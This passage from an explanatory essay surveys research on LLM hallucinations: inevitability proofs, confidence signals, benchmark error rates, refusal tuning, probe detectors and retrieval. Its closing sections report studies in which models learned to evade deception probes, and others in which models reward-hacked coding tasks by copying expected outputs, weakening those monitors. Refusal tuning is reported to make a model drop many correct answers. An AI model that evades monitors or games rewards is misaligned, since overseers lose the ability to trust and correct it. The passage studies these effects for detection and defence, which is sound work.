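This experiment shows that the scoring rule affects which method looks better, but not that accuracy scores caused the models' overconfidence. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models under different rules. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, and that classifying responses as right, wrong or declined leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess Honolulu".

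### Other arguments about inevitability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, respond to the proof that Mácha found too narrow, which shows that a model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. They prove that the probability of meeting one of those inputs can be made as small as one likes, given enough good training data. This is compatible with the result about birthdays, because the data are not good enough when a birthday never appears in the training text.

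Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves under stated assumptions that when a model combines its components' contributions, the combined answer can have more confidence than the components justify. Adding logits illustrates how this might happen. If one component favours Chicago over Honolulu by 1 logit, Chicago's probability is 73 per cent. If two components each do so, it is 88 per cent. That increase is reasonable if the components draw on independent evidence, but not if both respond to the same association.

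In Karpowicz's analysis of the transformer, the excess appears however one divides the logits, though its size depends on the division. It appears whether the answer is true or false, as Karpowicz accepts, so it can't be what makes an answer false. It might still help explain why some false answers are so confident.

### What low confidence indicates

A model's confidence is a better guide to whether it has learned about the subject than to whether its answer is correct. If a model has no stored information about Brenda Johnston, it should give "Portland" a low probability as her birthplace whether or not she was born there. A lucky correct answer then looks the same as an unassociated hallucination, and a detector that flags one will flag the other. If the model has learned a lot about Obama, it can give either "Honolulu" or "Chicago" with high confidence. Cheang and colleagues found this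 pattern in LLaMA, where the probability of an answer was a good sign of unassociated errors but no better than chance at detecting associated ones.

A model's confidence doesn't always match the information it has stored. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, many correct answers had low certainty even though the model had given them six times out of six under a plain prompt. A model can also have high confidence in an answer it hasn't learned, for example when a surname strongly suggests a nationality. Still, low confidence is better evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge than that its answer is false.

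A confident error is therefore the closest a language model comes to Ana's hallucination of a lavender bush, which she can't tell apart from seeing one. An uncertain guess is more like seeing a vague shape in fog, where the experience itself gives her a reason to doubt.

The comparison is limited because philosophers stipulate that Ana can't find any difference by reflection, whereas researchers have only found that particular signals fail to separate confident errors from correct answers. Other signals do somewhat better. In the final version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues report that a probe trained for the purpose reduced confident errors more than existing methods did. These errors depend on the prompt, since the same model answers the plain question correctly. Someone who suspects a mistake can ask again in different words, but Ana can't check her experience this way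 while the neuroscientist controls what she sees.

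## What follows for detecting and preventing hallucinations

Asking a model again in different words can expose a confident error about Obama, but it can't produce Brenda Johnston's birthplace if the model never learned it. Different errors need different remedies:

| What went wrong | Remedies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Training it to decline; detectors that read its hidden states | Correct answers disappear along with wrong ones |
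| A false association is stronger than the true one | Searching before answering; checking the answer against a source; editing the weights | Someone or something outside the model has to supply the right answer |
| The model can give the right answer but gives another | Rewording the question; sampling repeatedly; choosing among the samples | The model may repeat the same error |

Developers can't tell from a wrong answer alone which row it belongs to, so they usually have to combine remedies without knowing how many errors of each kind there are.

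### How often current models err and decline

The most recent closed-book figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of its factual recall test. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. This is different from the share of all answers that are wrong.

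One can work out the full breakdown for two leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22 per cent wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. If R is its percentage of right answers and W its percentage of wrong ones, then

R − W = 54

W = 0.11 × (100 − R)

which gives an R of about 59 and a W of about 5.

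| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

(The second row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Claude answers more questions correctly, and Gemini makes less than a quarter as many errors. Which is better depends on the penalty for errors. Claude scores 9 points higher if there is no penalty, but Gemini scores 8 points higher if each error loses a point. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 4 per cent, but a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

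Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which another model, Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Errors like these should be among the easiest to prevent, because the model already has a signal that something is wrong.

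Published figures for answering with web search are older. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports these accuracies for three leading models of 2025:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns use different sets of questions, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure what search adds. Still, the three models' results are much closer together with search than without it, as one would expect if search mostly makes up for missing knowledge. Even with search, the best model failed on about one question in six.

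### Training a model to decline

If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, the best it can do without searching is decline to answer. Refusal tuning can teach this, but when Cheang and colleagues tried it on LLaMA, the model also refused nearly 30 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

The training method matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of training models to choose between solving a question and passing it on, using six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In the simpler method, a model learned to output the label "solve" or "delegate" based on whether it had been able to solve the question before training. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning, made a choice and received a reward if the choice matched the label.

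Models trained on labels alone kept, on average, only 34 per cent of their original performance in mathematics and 20 per cent in science, whereas reinforcement learning preserved all of it. This loss also made the labels wrong, because a model that had learned to pick "solve" for a kind of question might no longer be able to solve it. These tasks required reasoning rather than recall, so refusal tuning on facts may do less harm, but anyone who trains a model to decline should retest what it can still answer.

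### Detecting invented names in long answers

Most of the detectors described so far judge one short answer at a time, but people often ask for several paragraphs, which mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them.

Open models answered thousands of prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each name, date or citation in the answers as supported or not. A linear probe learned to predict these labels from each token's hidden state in a layer near the end of the model. The score for a name or date is the highest score of any token in it, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A second version trains adapters, which are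 small additions to the model's weights, along with the probe.

The table gives the AUROC on answers from Llama-3.3-70B:

| | Long answers | Long medical answers | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes were not trained on medical prompts of this kind. Probes trained only on trivia did worse on long answers, by about 0.10, so a probe that does well on short questions may not be useful for detecting hallucinations in long answers. The adapters can change what the model writes, but a penalty for departing from the original model kept these changes very small. With this penalty, the AUROC was 0.89 on a smaller Llama.

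A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84 per cent of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81 per cent of them and wrongly marked 16 per cent of the unchanged details as errors. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be labelling mistakes, and some of its apparent successes may be cases where the probe and the labelling system made the same error.

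The probes can also miss errors that contain no invented name. Obeso and colleagues point out that many factual errors connect real things in the wrong way. "Obama was born in Chicago" is false, for example, but both the man and the city exist. Their labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but they designed the method for inventions. It probably works best on unassociated hallucinations, although they didn't sort the errors in this way.

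Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop a model in the middle of an answer. Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30 per cent of those attempts right. Replacing an answer with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for a token passed a threshold made the remaining answers more accurate. But reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real use.

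### How many alarms are real

A detector's usefulness depends on how common errors are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers are wrong, and a detector catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers and flags 10 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

- 50 are wrong, and the detector flags 40 of them.
- 950 are correct, and the detector flags 95 of them.

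Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or about 30 per cent. In general, if e is the error rate, c the share of errors the detector catches and f the share of correct answers it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = ce / (ce + f(1 − e))

Claude Fable 5.1 gets roughly 24 per cent of the *AA-Omniscience* questions it answers wrong. At a 24 per cent error rate, 72 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. When a model makes fewer errors, each alarm from an unchanged detector is therefore less likely to be correct.

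How useful a probe is depends as much on the kind of errors a model makes as on how many it makes. At a fixed cutoff, Cheang and colleagues' probe caught 87 per cent of unassociated errors and flagged 7.5 per cent of correct answers. For associated errors, the figures were 60 and 32 per cent. If 5 per cent of a model's answers were wrong, 38 per cent of the flagged answers would be errors if all the errors were unassociated, but only 9 per cent if all were associated. A model that has learned to decline questions about people it doesn't know may have mostly associated errors left, which would make it harder to monitor than one would expect from its low error rate.

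Long answers add to the problem. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, made about 63 checkable claims per answer on prompts like those of Obeso and colleagues. If 5 per cent of those claims were wrong, each answer would contain about three errors. A detector that caught 70 per cent of errors and flagged 10 per cent of correct claims would then flag about two errors and six correct claims per answer, and readers would soon learn to ignore it.

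Whether this is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. If the system in the first example refuses to answer whenever the detector sounds, it avoids 40 errors but loses 95 correct answers. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 75 per cent, which deducts 3 points for each error, refusing saves 120 points and loses 95. With a penalty of 1 point, refusing would clearly lower the score. If an alarm starts a web search instead, a false alarm takes only a little time and money, and the system searches for 135 answers instead of 1,000.

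### Bringing in the answer from outside

When a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace because it associates him more strongly with Chicago than with Honolulu, its internal signals resemble those of correct recall and its confidence may be high. The correct answer therefore has to come from a source outside the model.

The usual method is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents or the web and puts the relevant passages in the prompt, so that the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it. The search may miss the fact, the source may be wrong, or the model may misreport the source. If the model decides when to search and does so only when it is unsure, it will look up Brenda Johnston and skip Obama, even though associated errors are more likely with Obama.

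One can also check an answer after the model has written it. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had a small open model read a source document, a question and a finished answer. A classifier then checked for hallucinations using 18 kinds of measurements of the text and the small model's internal activity. The most useful measurement was how strongly each attention head attended to the source. The method needs no access to the model that wrote the answer, so it also works for closed systems such as GPT-4.

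Singh and colleagues tested seven reader models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on RAGTruth, which contains answers that six models wrote from supplied documents. The readers' AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.73 for an earlier method that used the internals of the model that wrote the answer. Even the smallest reader reached about 0.83. On a collection of documents and answers that the classifier hadn't trained on, the AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to length, because they had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000.

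This detector checks whether an answer agrees with a document, so it is a good test of whether the answer is true only if the document is reliable. If the document wrongly gave Chicago as Obama's birthplace, a perfect detector of this kind would flag the correct answer, "Honolulu".

A third option is to change the stored fact. Meng and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL by altering one feed-forward block. But Hochman and colleagues found backup routes in newer models, so an edit to one route might leave the old answer available through another. Editing also works only if someone has noticed the error and knows the correction, so it suits a falsehood that a model repeats to many users, such as a libel about a named person, but not the many errors that nobody has found yet.

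### Rewording, sampling and choosing

Models make some errors even though they can produce the right answer, and correcting these errors doesn't require outside help. Simhi and colleagues corrected some of them by rewording the prompt to include an instruction to be accurate.

Models also sometimes miss questions they usually get right. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4 per cent.

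Taking a majority vote among several samples can remove such slips. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each sample is independent. If the model names Honolulu 90 per cent of the time, a majority of five samples will name it 99 per cent of the time. But if the model names Chicago 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five will name it 68 per cent of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model favours, so it makes persistent errors more frequent. Withholding an answer when the samples disagree, as in Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, is safer.

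When possible, it is better to choose among samples by some measure other than frequency. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B write up to 256 corrections or retractions for each false claim. They then selected one using either probes that read the model's hidden states or the model's ratings from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, choosing with probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing with ratings. The candidates were the same, so the hidden states contained information about quality that the ratings didn't reflect. But no selection method can help if the right answer isn't among the candidates, which sometimes happened even when Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers for each question.

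### Using probes as a training reward

Choosing among candidates was one part of a larger system. Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and their main aim was to use probes to train a model to hallucinate less. As Gemma writes a long answer, the system takes these steps:

1. A probe finds each checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
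3. If this probability is high enough, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. During training, two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. Their scores, combined with ratings for readability and relevance, become the reward.

The probes learned from examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled with the help of web search. Using Gemini itself to grade every attempt in the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 by the researchers' estimate, while the probes cost about $3,800.

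The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the later parts of the answer more accurate. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary, adds that inserting the untrained model's corrections already gave about 25 of those 35 points. Overall, the untrained model with the same monitoring did roughly half as well as the complete system. Much of the improvement therefore comes from monitoring the model and correcting it as it writes rather than from training it.

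The monitor used a strict threshold. About 85 per cent of its alarms were right, but it missed 44 per cent of the hallucinations. Of the hallucinations the monitor caught, the model corrected 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the rest. Overall, the system corrected or properly retracted about 32 of every 100 hallucinations.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its 10-point improvement didn't come from writing less. The number did fall to 59.1 when the system inserted corrections. A more serious concern is that Gemini both labelled the training examples and graded the results, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

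### Whether training teaches a model to evade the detector

A model rewarded for low probe scores could learn to state fewer falsehoods, or to state falsehoods that the probe misses. In the second case, the model is no more truthful and the detector no longer works. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of probes for deception, distinguishes two ways a model can evade a probe. It can change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects a deceptive answer, or it can change its text, for example by adding a persuasive justification. Prasad and colleagues blocked the first way. During training, their probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text produced by the model in training, so changes to that model's own hidden states did not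 directly affect the reward.

The second way remained open, but there is little sign that the model used it. Hallucinations fell when measured by Gemini, which checked claims by searching the web rather than reading hidden states. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they read the trained model or the original, so they still worked as detectors after training. That comparison used a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues say further training might change the result.

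*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) summarises earlier work in which training with lie detectors taught models either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the set-up. It also describes an experiment in which models learned to evade simple linear probes but not probes that combine information from many tokens.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review on the forum LessWrong, tries to explain the difference. The "most forbidden technique" is a nickname for training a model against the tools that monitor it. In the experiment where models evaded simple probes, they were rewarded for producing harmful text that the probe missed, so no honest strategy could earn a high reward. In Goodfire's experiment, an honest strategy was easy to find because the model could state what it knew and otherwise admit ignorance.

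*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which kept updating the probes during training, fits this explanation. Models under pressure to lie learned to write coherent text that challenged false premises or disclosed what they had concealed. Models that received harmful requests often produced broken text instead, and openly refused at most 1 per cent of the time.

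A probe can also go out of date when the model isn't trained against it. According to the LessWrong review, *The Obfuscation Atlas* trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by copying the expected result into the code. Ordinary training, with no penalty from a probe, lowered the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on these tasks still scored 1.00, so the cheating could still be detected, but not from the features the old probes used. A developer therefore needs to retest any detector after changing the model.

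Training with a probe as the reward could also miss some hallucinations even if the model doesn't learn to evade the probe. If the probe rates "Obama was born in Chicago" as true because Obama and Chicago are strongly associated, the reward won't discourage the error. Training could then remove guesses about little-known people but leave confident errors about famous ones, while the probe's scores steadily improve. Prasad and colleagues didn't divide the errors by type, so their results don't show whether this happened.

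### What a shared process implies for detection

A detector could work even if hallucination and recall are the same process, because it needn't read the process that produced the answer. Obeso and colleagues tested probes on five models by having each model read text that the others had written. The probes' AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what it was when a model read its own answers. The reading model had not made the errors, so its probe must have relied mostly on the text.

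Such a judge is limited by its own knowledge. In the same experiment, larger models made better detectors, and every detector did worse on text written by larger models, perhaps because those models stated facts that the detector had never learned. Two models trained on similar text may also share a false association, which is a reason to check important claims against documents as well as another model.

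A distinct mechanism does not guarantee a reliable remedy either. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a feature in a 27-billion-parameter model, similar to those in smaller models, that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. But steering with such features to improve calibration induced hallucinations instead. The Polish models had an almost perfect signal for invented athletes and still described them as if they were real. Even a mechanism that was active only when a model was guessing would also flag correct guesses.
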